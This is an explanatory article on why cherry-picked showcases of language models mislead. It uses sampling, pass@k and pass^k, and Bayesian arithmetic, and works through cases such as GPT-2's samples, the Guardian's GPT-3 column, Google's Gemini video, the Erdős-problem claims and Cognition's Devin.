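# Judging language models: why cherry-picked demonstrations mislead, and what controlled tests, usage and revenue show

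## What demonstrations, tests and market evidence each measure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) release new versions several times a year. With each release, the developer publishes striking examples of the model's work, test scores, and sometimes user numbers or revenue as evidence that the model is good. Buyers, journalists and governments then have to work out how good it actually is. This is harder than judging a washing machine, because a language model doesn't do roughly the same thing every time it is used.

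Suppose a mail-order furniture firm receives 2,000 complaints a month and wants a model to draft the replies. Its managers have watched a launch video in which a model answers a furious customer tactfully, gets the facts right and offers the correct refund. They want to know whether to expect replies that good on a typical day.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model writes in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI's programming guide *Advanced usage* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token it knows. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which is called sampling. The drawn token joins the text and affects the next draw. A 150-word reply to a complaint takes about 200 draws, and an early one can change the rest of the letter, for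 example by opening it with "We will refund" instead of "We will look into".

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, an 88% chance at 0.5 and a 62% chance at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's chance approaches 100%.

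Some developers no longer let programmers set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, for example, allow only the standard setting of 1.0, according to Real Python. Where zero is available, some variation remains, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of it to rounding. Computers round large sums, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because that size depends on how busy the server is, other people's traffic can change one customer's answer.

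Perfect repeatability would not make a model's drafts better. A firm that fixed every setting would get the same draft for the same complaint, whether good or bad, and no two customers write the same complaint. Lowering the temperature can also make results worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested a programming model called DeepSWE-preview on a set of real software bugs. In one set-up, it fixed 31.4% of them at a temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero.

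How much the answers vary depends on the task and the model. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) put 41 data-science questions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a hundred times each. On easy questions about preparing data, its score did not vary. On hard questions about fitting predictive models, full successes and failures were about equally common. Current models are much steadier, though not uniformly so. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat of every variant in a family, those five averaged 85.8%. That figure is probably lower than it would be in everyday use, because the Google team built the test from questions that at least one recent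 model had already got wrong.

### Agents chain many steps together

Developers increasingly sell models as agents. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is another program, such as a database search or a payment system. The furniture firm's agent might look up the order, read the returns policy, issue a refund and then write the letter. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents are hard to test because they work over many turns, change things in the world as they go, and adapt to what they find. If the agent looks up the wrong order, every later step will be about that order, and it will have issued the refund by the time it writes the letter.

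Small random differences therefore grow over the course of a run. Bjarnason and his co-authors collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same agent on the same bug often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then tried different solutions. Each agent attempted the same 500 bugs ten times, and its best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings.

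*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out a textbook formula for chains of steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, then $t$ steps in a row succeed with probability $p^t$. At 95% per step, a ten-step job succeeds 60% of the time and a twenty-step job 36%. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the agent never repairs its own mistakes.

Real agents do not fit the formula well. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of tasks one at a time, which predicts a 35% pass rate on chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7% of them. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checked only the last task in a chain and the earlier results that later ones depended on, and part is probably real competence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the formula as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed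 law" and reports that long runs tend to end either fine or badly derailed. An agent's record on single steps can overstate or understate its record on whole jobs, so the furniture firm has to test it on whole jobs.

### Quality as a distribution

For a person choosing a model, quality is the distribution of results over the tasks that person cares about, at a given cost. The distribution is how often each kind of result occurs, from excellent to harmful, so a single output can't show it. The tasks matter because the same model may serve a software company well and a furniture retailer badly. Cost matters because a developer can often get better results by using more computing time on each answer, which the buyer may not want to pay for.

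An average score hides much of the variation in individual results between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one mid-range coding agent five times on the same 32 cases. The agent's overall quality score barely changed between runs (a mean of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94), but only 15 cases passed every time. One failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

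The shape of the distribution can matter more to a buyer than its average. Suppose the furniture firm sorts its complaints into three types and measures the success rate (the share of drafts good enough to send) for two models:

| Type of complaint | Share of mail | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 60% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong charge | 30% | 92% | 90% |
| Injury or legal threat | 10% | 36% | 90% |
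| All complaints | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy. A firm that can route the injury letters to a person should choose Model A, which gets 96% of the remaining mail right. For a firm that can't sort its mail, Model A is the riskier choice, because its failures are concentrated where a bad letter does the most damage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

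Failures also differ in severity. The Princeton team tested 15 models partly on a simulated airline service desk, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The newest models broke the desk's rules much less often than older ones. Across all the models, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, and severe violations were rare. In a success rate, a clumsy sentence and a refund of the wrong amount each count as one failure, although the wrong refund does the firm more harm.

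### Can it, how often, and is it worth paying for

People who ask whether a model "can" answer complaints may mean whether it can ever produce a good reply, how often it does, or whether it is worth the money. The software company Red Hat's advice on testing distinguishes capability, consistency and efficiency in much the same way. Arguments about AI make no progress when one side is answering the first question and the other the second.

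Different measures of success can give very different results for the same system. In another set-up, DeepSWE-preview fixed a bug on 34.4% of attempts. Given five attempts at each bug, it fixed 52.9% of the bugs at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). A programmer who can easily discard bad attempts using automatic checks can get close to the 52.9%, but someone who needs the job done right every time has to plan around the 15.5%.

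Whether a model is worth paying for depends on facts about the buyer as well as the model. Say a clerk at the furniture firm needs ten minutes to write a reply and two minutes to check a draft, and writes the reply from scratch whenever the draft is bad. With a success rate of $p$, the average complaint takes

$$2 + 10(1-p)$$

minutes. At 90% that comes to three minutes, a saving of seven. At 20% it comes to ten minutes, and the model is useless even as a gift. The model's price then comes off whatever the clerk saves.

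That calculation assumes the clerk catches every bad draft. If the firm sends drafts unread, it also saves the two minutes of checking, but at a 90% success rate it sends out 200 bad letters a month. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues argue that buyers should demand more reliability the more a system does on its own. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

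### Four kinds of evidence

The launch video is a demonstration, an example of a model's output presented to show what the model can do. It answers the first question, whether the model can ever do this. The developer usually makes the demonstration and decides which attempt the public sees. Choosing examples by how they turned out is called cherry-picking. The viewer doesn't know the denominator, the number of attempts from which the example came. The furniture firm learns from the video that the model can write a tactful, accurate reply. It learns very little about how the model would handle the next 2,000 complaints, and the more attempts the developer made, the less the firm learns.

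A controlled test answers the second question for a stated set of tasks. The tester fixes the tasks and the marking rule beforehand and counts every attempt. A benchmark is a test that other people can reuse to compare models. Developers, universities and independent groups all run controlled tests. The test's builder chooses the tasks, and a developer reporting its own scores can still choose which scores to publish and under what conditions to run the tests. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, describes a small example. OpenAI prompted its new model GPT-4o to reason step by step on a general-knowledge exam and published its score of 88.7% beside rivals' scores from tests without that prompt. Under the same conditions as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

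Published benchmarks may also differ greatly from the buyer's work. Most cover fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs or solving mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Chan advised readers to test models on their own tasks where they could. The furniture firm could pick a few hundred old complaints at random, run each candidate model on every complaint several times, and have staff mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. This would give each model a success rate on the firm's own mail, using complaints that no developer had helped choose.

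Usage and revenue figures are evidence of how other people have answered the third question. They record whether customers choose a model and keep paying for it at the going price. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people value from such choices. The developer holds most of the records and chooses which figures to announce and when. It often announces run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. Surveys give an outside view. If thousands of companies pay for a model, the furniture firm can infer that many of them find it useful, though perhaps for a different task, such as writing software. A count of users also combines heavy and light use. In polling by Epoch AI, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Customers may also keep paying for bad answers if they cannot recognize them.

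Deployment outcomes are measured results from real work, such as time taken, errors made or drafts accepted. They answer the second and third questions together, under a buyer's real working conditions, including tired staff and missing order numbers. Employers and researchers produce them, sometimes with the developer's help, and the employer or the developer often decides which projects become public. The furniture firm could produce its own by giving clerks drafts for a random half of its complaints over three months, then comparing the two halves on minutes per reply, wrong refunds and the number of customers who write back angrier. No other evidence is more relevant to the managers' decision, but it is slow and expensive to gather, and the developer may well have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

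## Working out how much selection weakens a showcase

The furniture firm's managers may never learn how many replies the developer tried before choosing the one in the launch video, but even a rough guess lets them work out how strong the video is as evidence.

### Choosing among outputs, prompts and set-ups

The simplest way for the video team to select is to give the model one complaint ten times and keep the best letter. The team can also select among prompts, trying twenty complaints and filming the one the model handles best. And it can vary the set-up, including the temperature, the computing time for each answer, the tools the model may use, and the cuts and corrections an editor makes afterwards. Ten outputs for each of twenty complaints in three set-ups make 600 letters. A caption reading "best of ten" would still be true of the best of the 600, because that letter also beat the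 other nine written for the same complaint in the same set-up.

Small changes in the wording of a request can matter a good deal. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) shows unselected results from four slightly different requests for the opening of a story, each run five times on OpenAI's model of that year. The quality differed radically from one wording to another. In 4 of 24 tries the model produced something other than a story, such as a copyright notice.

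Rerunning a prompt can expose selection among outputs but miss selection among prompts. Suppose a model answers 5% of complaints perfectly every time and fails on the other 95% every time. Repeating a prompt doesn't help the developer, but trying thirty different complaints gives a 79% chance of finding at least one that works. The developer can then use that complaint in a live demonstration, and the model will answer it perfectly every time.

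Editing can raise the odds that a single demonstration looks successful. The agent with a 95% success rate per step has a 36% chance of finishing a twenty-step job. If the team films the job in pieces and reshoots any failed step once, each step has a 99.75% chance of success, and the finished video has a 95% chance of showing no failures.

### How much one success should change a buyer's mind

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The developer has at least one success to show with probability

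$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds one time in twenty, its developer has a 40% chance of getting at least one success to show from ten tries and a 92% chance from fifty. The developer of the twenty-step agent can get a flawless demonstration without reshooting individual steps, since ten complete recordings will include at least one flawless run about 99% of the time.

Suppose the managers think the model in the video is equally likely to be a strong one, which writes a good reply 50% of the time, or a weak one, which does so 5% of the time. Bayes' rule tells them how to revise that opinion. They multiply the odds they started with by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the model is strong divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is weak:

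$$\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{video})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{video})}=\frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{1-(1-0.5)^n}{1-(1-0.05)^n}$$

| Tries behind the video | Chance of a success to show, strong model | Same, weak model | Likelihood ratio | Managers' new probability that the model is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
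| 25 | almost 100% | 72% | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 to 1 | 52% |

The letter on the screen is the same in every row. It is good evidence if it came from a single try, but if it was the best of fifty, it should barely change the managers' minds. If they started out sceptical, believing the weak model four times as likely as the better one, a single unselected success would raise the probability they give the better model from 20% to 71%. The best of fifty would raise it only to 21%.

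The managers usually won't know $n$, but they can average each model's chances over the values they find plausible. If one, ten and fifty tries seem equally likely, the strong model produces a showcase 83% of the time on average and the weak one 46%, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. This is much closer to the ratio at the bottom of the table than to the one at the top, because the weak model produces a showcase mostly when its developer has tried many times.

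The table assumes that "ten tries" means the developer made a fixed ten attempts and picked a good one. If the developer instead stopped at the first success, and that came on the tenth try, the viewer also learns that the first nine tries failed. A strong model would produce nine failures and then a success about once in a thousand runs, and a weak model about 32 times in a thousand, so the evidence favours the weak model by 32 to 1.

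### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use the same arithmetic for pass@k (at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all $k$ succeed). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs the same request to succeed every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success over repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

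To estimate either one, a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and works out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs would have passed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The tester then averages over tasks. Suppose the furniture firm generates ten drafts for one complaint and finds six good. There are 120 ways to choose three drafts from ten. Only 4 of those groups contain no good draft, so pass@3 is 97%. All three drafts are good in 20 of the 120, so pass^3 is 17%. Cubing the observed 60% would give 22%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

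The labels pass@k and pass^k differ by one character, and people mix them up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, reports a pass^8 result from *τ-bench* as "pass@8". Readers can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the score with the success rate for a single attempt, since pass@k is never below that rate and pass^k is never above it.

In a simulated shop, an agent handled returns, exchanges and cancellations for customers played by another language model. It passed a task only if the shop's database ended up exactly right and its replies contained the required information. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all of eight attempts, was about 25%.

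That is a steep drop, but the figure would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%, if every task had been equally hard. GPT-4o must have got some of the tasks right nearly every time. DeepSWE-preview's results show the same uneven difficulty. If all the bugs it was given had been equally hard, its 34.4% success rate would have produced a pass@5 of 88% instead of 52.9%. When tasks differ in difficulty, a developer gains less from retrying the same prompt than the simple formula predicts, and more from searching for an easy prompt.

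Accuracy has improved quickly since 2024, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability across the models they tested. One of their measures scores each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. When the score is low, a single recording of the task could easily have gone the other way.

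### The best of many drafts on a graded scale

Letters are rarely just good or bad. Suppose the firm's staff mark drafts out of 100, and one model's marks follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. Statisticians have worked out how far above the mean the best of $n$ draws will fall on average:

| Drafts to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected mark of the best draft |
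|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99 |

A viewer who knows that a letter is the best of ten can subtract about one and a half standard deviations to estimate the quality of an ordinary one. Picking the best of ten drafts adds 18 points, and writing another ninety adds 12 more. If a viewer can't tell whether the developer made 80 attempts or 120, guessing 100 causes little error in the estimate, but confusing one attempt with ten causes a large one.

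The gain from selection is proportional to the standard deviation, so showcases favour erratic models. A steadier model with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4 writes better letters on average. But its best letter of a hundred would score about 80, compared with the erratic model's 90, so managers who compared the two developers' videos would buy the worse model.

### Ten good replies in a row

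A developer might respond by showing ten good replies. If nobody selected them, they are much better evidence than one, but the model could still fail often. A model with a failure rate of $f$ gets ten out of ten with probability $(1-f)^{10}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 26%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, ten straight successes rule out only failure rates above roughly 26%. On the furniture firm's 2,000 monthly complaints, a 26% failure rate would mean about 520 bad letters.

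For longer perfect records, the same limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. It falls to 3% after 100 successes and to 1% after about 300. At that level, marking errors start to matter. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, cleaned up examples from ten existing benchmarks and found that the leading models of 2024 still failed some simple tasks. Before the cleanup, wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions had made those failures hard to distinguish from faults in the tests.

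A streak can be a selected result too. If a model with a 26% failure rate writes a hundred replies, the chance of getting at least ten good ones in a row is about three in four. A developer could film the whole session, publish only that stretch, and truthfully call it uncut.

### The GPT-2 release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, became known for a sample in which GPT-2 continued a mock news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Few people outside the company could check how typical the sample was, because OpenAI held back the full model over fears of misuse and released a much smaller one.

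OpenAI published part of the denominator by listing how many tries each displayed text sample took. It picked the unicorn story from ten attempts and labeled it "10 tries". Of the other seven samples, three came from a first try and one from a second. An essay on the American Civil War took 5 tries, and a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. In total, the eight texts came from 70 attempts.

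By the earlier table, a best-of-ten story favours a 50% model over a 5% model by 2.5 to 1. For the Kennedy speech, the ratio is 1.4 to 1 if OpenAI generated all 25 attempts before picking one. The label would also fit if OpenAI stopped at the first acceptable speech after 24 failures, but that would be strong evidence that GPT-2 was bad at such speeches.

The labels count only the tries at each prompt and leave out any prompts that OpenAI tried and dropped, so even a first-try sample can be cherry-picked. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it had hand-chosen the samples and was "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed they were "not too unrepresentative". If the company had tried ten prompts once each and kept one sample, the label "first try" would have been accurate, but the sample would have been no stronger evidence than a best of ten.

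For a buyer, the most useful sentence in the post was an estimate of the success rate. GPT-2 seemed able to write reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do poorly on technical or obscure ones. Although the estimate was informal, with no stated marking rule, it was more informative than the unicorn story. It also makes that story less surprising, because a model with a 50% success rate produces at least one reasonable text in ten tries 99.9% of the time. The eight chosen texts make up only 11% of the 70 attempts, which doesn't contradict the 50% estimate, since OpenAI may have passed over several reasonable stories to find a memorable one.

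Three months later OpenAI published 250,000 random, unselected samples from each of four sizes of GPT-2, including the full model, which it was then sharing only with partners. These were generated at a temperature of 1. For each size, it published another 250,000 in which each token was drawn from only the 40 highest-scoring candidates. OpenAI had used a similar restriction for its showcase. The restriction made machine-written text easier to detect. OpenAI's simple detectors had an accuracy in the mid-90s per cent with it, and between the mid-70s and high 80s without it. Anyone could now mark a random hundred samples and estimate, with a margin of error, how often GPT-2 wrote coherent prose. Showing the model's range on particular prompts would have required unselected answers to those prompts.

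The leading models of 2026 routinely write a coherent page of text. The same calculations now apply to harder showcases, such as a working program or a long task that an agent completes alone.

### When the audience knows how the sample was selected

Selection can sometimes make evidence better. Suppose half the developers who approach the furniture firm have the strong model, which succeeds 50% of the time, and half have the weak one, which succeeds 5% of the time. If the firm asks each developer for a single attempt and buys if it succeeds, it turns away half the strong models and accepts 5% of the weak ones, so it makes the wrong decision 27.5% of the time. If each developer makes exactly four attempts and submits the best, the firm turns away only 6% of the strong models and accepts 19% of the weak ones, and its error rate falls to about 12%. With fifty attempts, the firm accepts almost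 every weak model too, and its error rate rises to 46%.

The firm gains from the four-attempt rule because it hears about every developer who had nothing to show. People who watch launch videos don't hear about these developers, because a developer with no good attempt doesn't publish a video.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when such selection helps a judge who sees results on a continuous scale. In their basic model, each result is $x=\theta+\varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the true quality and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Somebody who wants a favourable verdict draws $k$ results and shows the judge only the highest. The judge knows $k$ and corrects for the selection. One of their examples is the French *agrégation*, an examination for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects and choose which one to be tested on.

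The highest of $k$ draws lies below a given value only if all $k$ do. If a single draw's noise lies below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, the noise in the highest therefore does so with probability $F(x)^k$. Raising $F$ to a power moves the whole distribution upwards, which a judge who knows $k$ can simply subtract. It may also change the spread, and the spread decides whether the judge gains:

- With normal noise the best results bunch together, so selection makes the evidence more precise. In the furniture example, a single random draft has a standard deviation of 12 points around the model's average. The best of ten, after the correction of 18 points, has one of only 7. It is about as informative as the average of three random drafts.
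- With exponential noise, where extremely high draws are more common, the best of ten varies more than a single draw does. Freak results dominate, and selection harms the judge.
- With noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, selection shifts the results by $\log k$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The judge neither gains nor loses.

In general, when a single result is shown, selection helps if $\log(-\log F(x))$ is concave in $x$ and harms if it is convex. For the Gumbel distribution, this function is a straight line.

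These results compare one selected draft with one random draft. Seeing all ten drafts would be better still, because their average has a standard deviation of under 4 points. Choosing from more drafts is a poor substitute for showing them all. With normal noise, the best draft would reveal the true quality as the number of drafts grew without limit, but Di Tillio and colleagues call the rate of convergence "extremely slow" in the 2017 working version of their paper. Even the best of a thousand drafts is only about as informative as eight random ones.

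The hardest condition for a showcase to meet is that the audience knows $k$. Di Tillio and colleagues found that where selection helps, a little uncertainty about $k$ does little harm, while larger uncertainty tends to hurt the judge. Suppose the managers think it equally likely that the letter was picked from one, ten or a hundred drafts. They no longer know whether to subtract 0, 18 or 30 points, and the standard deviation of their error rises to about 15. They would have learned more from one draft chosen at random. They also need to know how much the model's drafts vary, which they can't learn from a single letter.

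A judge who doesn't suspect selection can do worse. As $k$ grows, such a judge ends up accepting nearly everything, strong or weak, and the evidence becomes worthless. Real audiences may be closer to this judge than to the well-informed one. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier version of the model, in which the people selecting the evidence behaved as the theory predicted but the people evaluating it deviated significantly from the theory's predictions.

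## Checking how a showcase was made

The arithmetic of selection assumes that the audience sees an output as the model produced it, which is often not the case. The maker of a showcase can join the best parts of several outputs, cut out delays, hide a hint given to the model or pick a task whose answer is already published. Outsiders have learned how several famous showcases were made, sometimes because the maker published the details.

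### Joining the best parts of several drafts

In September 2020 The Guardian ran a "robot-written" opinion column on why people have nothing to fear from AI. Readers shared it more than 46,000 times. *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) describes how the newspaper made it. Liam Porr, a computer science student, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate eight articles from a prompt that supplied the argument and an introduction. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who had commissioned the column, then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking.

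Splicing improves a text far more than picking the best of eight does. Suppose an essay has six paragraphs and the model writes each one well half the time. One essay in 64 is then good throughout, and eight attempts produce at least one such essay only 12% of the time. An editor who can take each paragraph from a different draft needs just one good version of each, and gets all six 98% of the time. (This assumes that paragraphs from different drafts fit together, which in an opinion column they more or less do.)

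The Guardian disclosed the editing at the end of the column. Some readers objected that they could not tell how much of the quality came from GPT-3, and Charlie Beckett, a media professor, said he would have liked to see the raw outputs. Fontanella-Khan replied that the paper edits human writers too, that printing all eight pieces would have been too much, and that the column showed the best GPT-3 could do. Her first point is a fair defence of the column as journalism, but the column was not one of the eight essays, so readers could not judge from it how good GPT-3's best essay was.

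### Hints off screen and missing waits

Google introduced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, gestures and performs a sleight-of-hand trick while the model seems to watch and talk. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts.

Google published many of those prompts on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) includes Gemini's responses to three photographs of a hand playing rock, paper, scissors. Gemini described the fist alone as a person knocking on a wooden door, and the two extended fingers as a symbol for the number two. It named the game when it was given all three photographs at once, with the words "Hint: it's a game."

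A game in which a ball moves between three cups took more preparation. The prompt numbered the cups, gave a format for recording the ball's position, and worked through two swaps with the answers filled in. Gemini then got a third swap right. Chen added that Gemini would not always succeed, and that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

Worked examples are a normal way to use a model, and a business can write them once and reuse them for every customer. The hint is harder to excuse because only someone who already knows the answer can supply it, so it's missing when people would want the model's help. The waiting time also matters, since a slow answer may be fine for sorting photographs but useless in a conversation.

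Google disclosed in an opening caption that it had shortened the video's sequences, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. It disclosed the reduced waiting times and shortened answers in a note below the video, which viewers had to click "more" to read. Neither the caption nor the note, as the firm quoted them, mentioned still images or typed prompts. Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened parts. Her defence does not address the impression that Gemini was following live video and speech.

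In 2024 an American advertising watchdog asked whether Google's video demonstrating Gemini accurately showed the model's speed and how it handled voice and video. Google agreed to unlist the video, but people could still watch it alongside the post explaining how Google had made it. The watchdog closed the matter without ruling on the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

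### Answers already in print

A showcase can be unedited and still mislead about the difficulty of the task. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website the problems came from, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake, The Decoder reported. An earlier post by the mathematician Mark Sellke had described the problems more carefully, as "listed as open".

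The searching was impressive in its own right. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which appeared the following month, presents the results as literature search. One problem came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. The solution to another was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, with most of the work in an earlier paper in German. A mathematician would gladly pay for a tool that does this, but finding a published solution is a different ability from proving something new, which is what Weil's post had advertised.

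The same paper includes a case in which nobody had asked for a search. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof of half the answer. They worked out the other half themselves, then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, and that his proof of the half GPT-5 had proved was exactly the same. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's argument from its training data without naming him, and the two researchers, both experts in the field, had not recognized it.

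Even people who knew that a problem might already have been solved could miss an earlier solution. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Ten days later the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

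Real solutions have since become common. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on the "unit distance" problem, which dated from 1946. Research teams have also begun reporting how many problems their models attempted. A team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked open and in January 2026 reported four new solutions and nine overlooked ones that were already in the literature. Had it not checked the literature, it could have announced thirteen new solutions. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Epoch AI has turned Bloom's collection into a formal benchmark.

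### Devin: from launch video to ordinary use

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called "the first AI software engineer". Devin was a coding agent with its own command line, editor and web browser. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented seven examples of its work. In the last one, Devin took on a job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The company also said that Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork". The Pragmatic Engineer quoted that line in a sceptical article that month, *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*.

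Cognition published a test score in the same announcement. On a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software, Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues without help. The previous best unaided system had resolved 1.96%. That was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven.

How good a software demonstration looks depends heavily on the choice of task. In *LLMs Are the Ultimate Demoware*, a programmer recalls making sales dashboards that were useless day to day but looked good in meetings, because the demonstration featured a salesperson whose numbers suited the dashboards. Cognition likewise chose this job from the many listed on Upwork.

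In April 2024 Carl Brown, a veteran software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video step by step. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports his complaint that Devin did not complete the advertised task. The client had asked for instructions for running an existing image-recognition program on Amazon's servers, but Devin wrote and debugged code instead. Brown argued that some of the bugs it fixed were in files it had created itself, and that the program's own instructions still worked after a one-line change. Brown did the job himself in about half an hour. Timestamps in the video suggested that Devin's work stretched over many hours and into the next day.

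None of this shows that Devin couldn't write code. Cognition's launch post described the clip fairly accurately, as Devin debugging code to run a vision model and compiling a report. The problem was presenting the clip as a completed freelance job. To support that claim, Cognition would have had to show a client accepting and paying for the work.

Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, gave a more informative demonstration at a conference later that year, because the audience could see a first attempt and what kind of correction it needed. He had asked Devin to build a game in which players match conference speakers' names to their faces. The first version showed the names with the photographs, which gave away the answers. Wu left the fault in and said he might not have specified the task precisely enough, according to AI Engineer.

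A research company, Answer.AI, then supplied what the videos lacked. Its team had found plenty of enthusiasm for Devin online but few detailed accounts of anyone using it, so the team spent a month giving it real work and published every task in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). The results by type of task were:

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
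| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All tasks | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Two of Devin's three successes came at the start. It copied data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet, then built a tracker for the historical positions of planets, which a team member requested entirely from his phone. If the team had stopped and written a review then, it would have reported a perfect record. Devin succeeded at only one of the other eighteen tasks, and the team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

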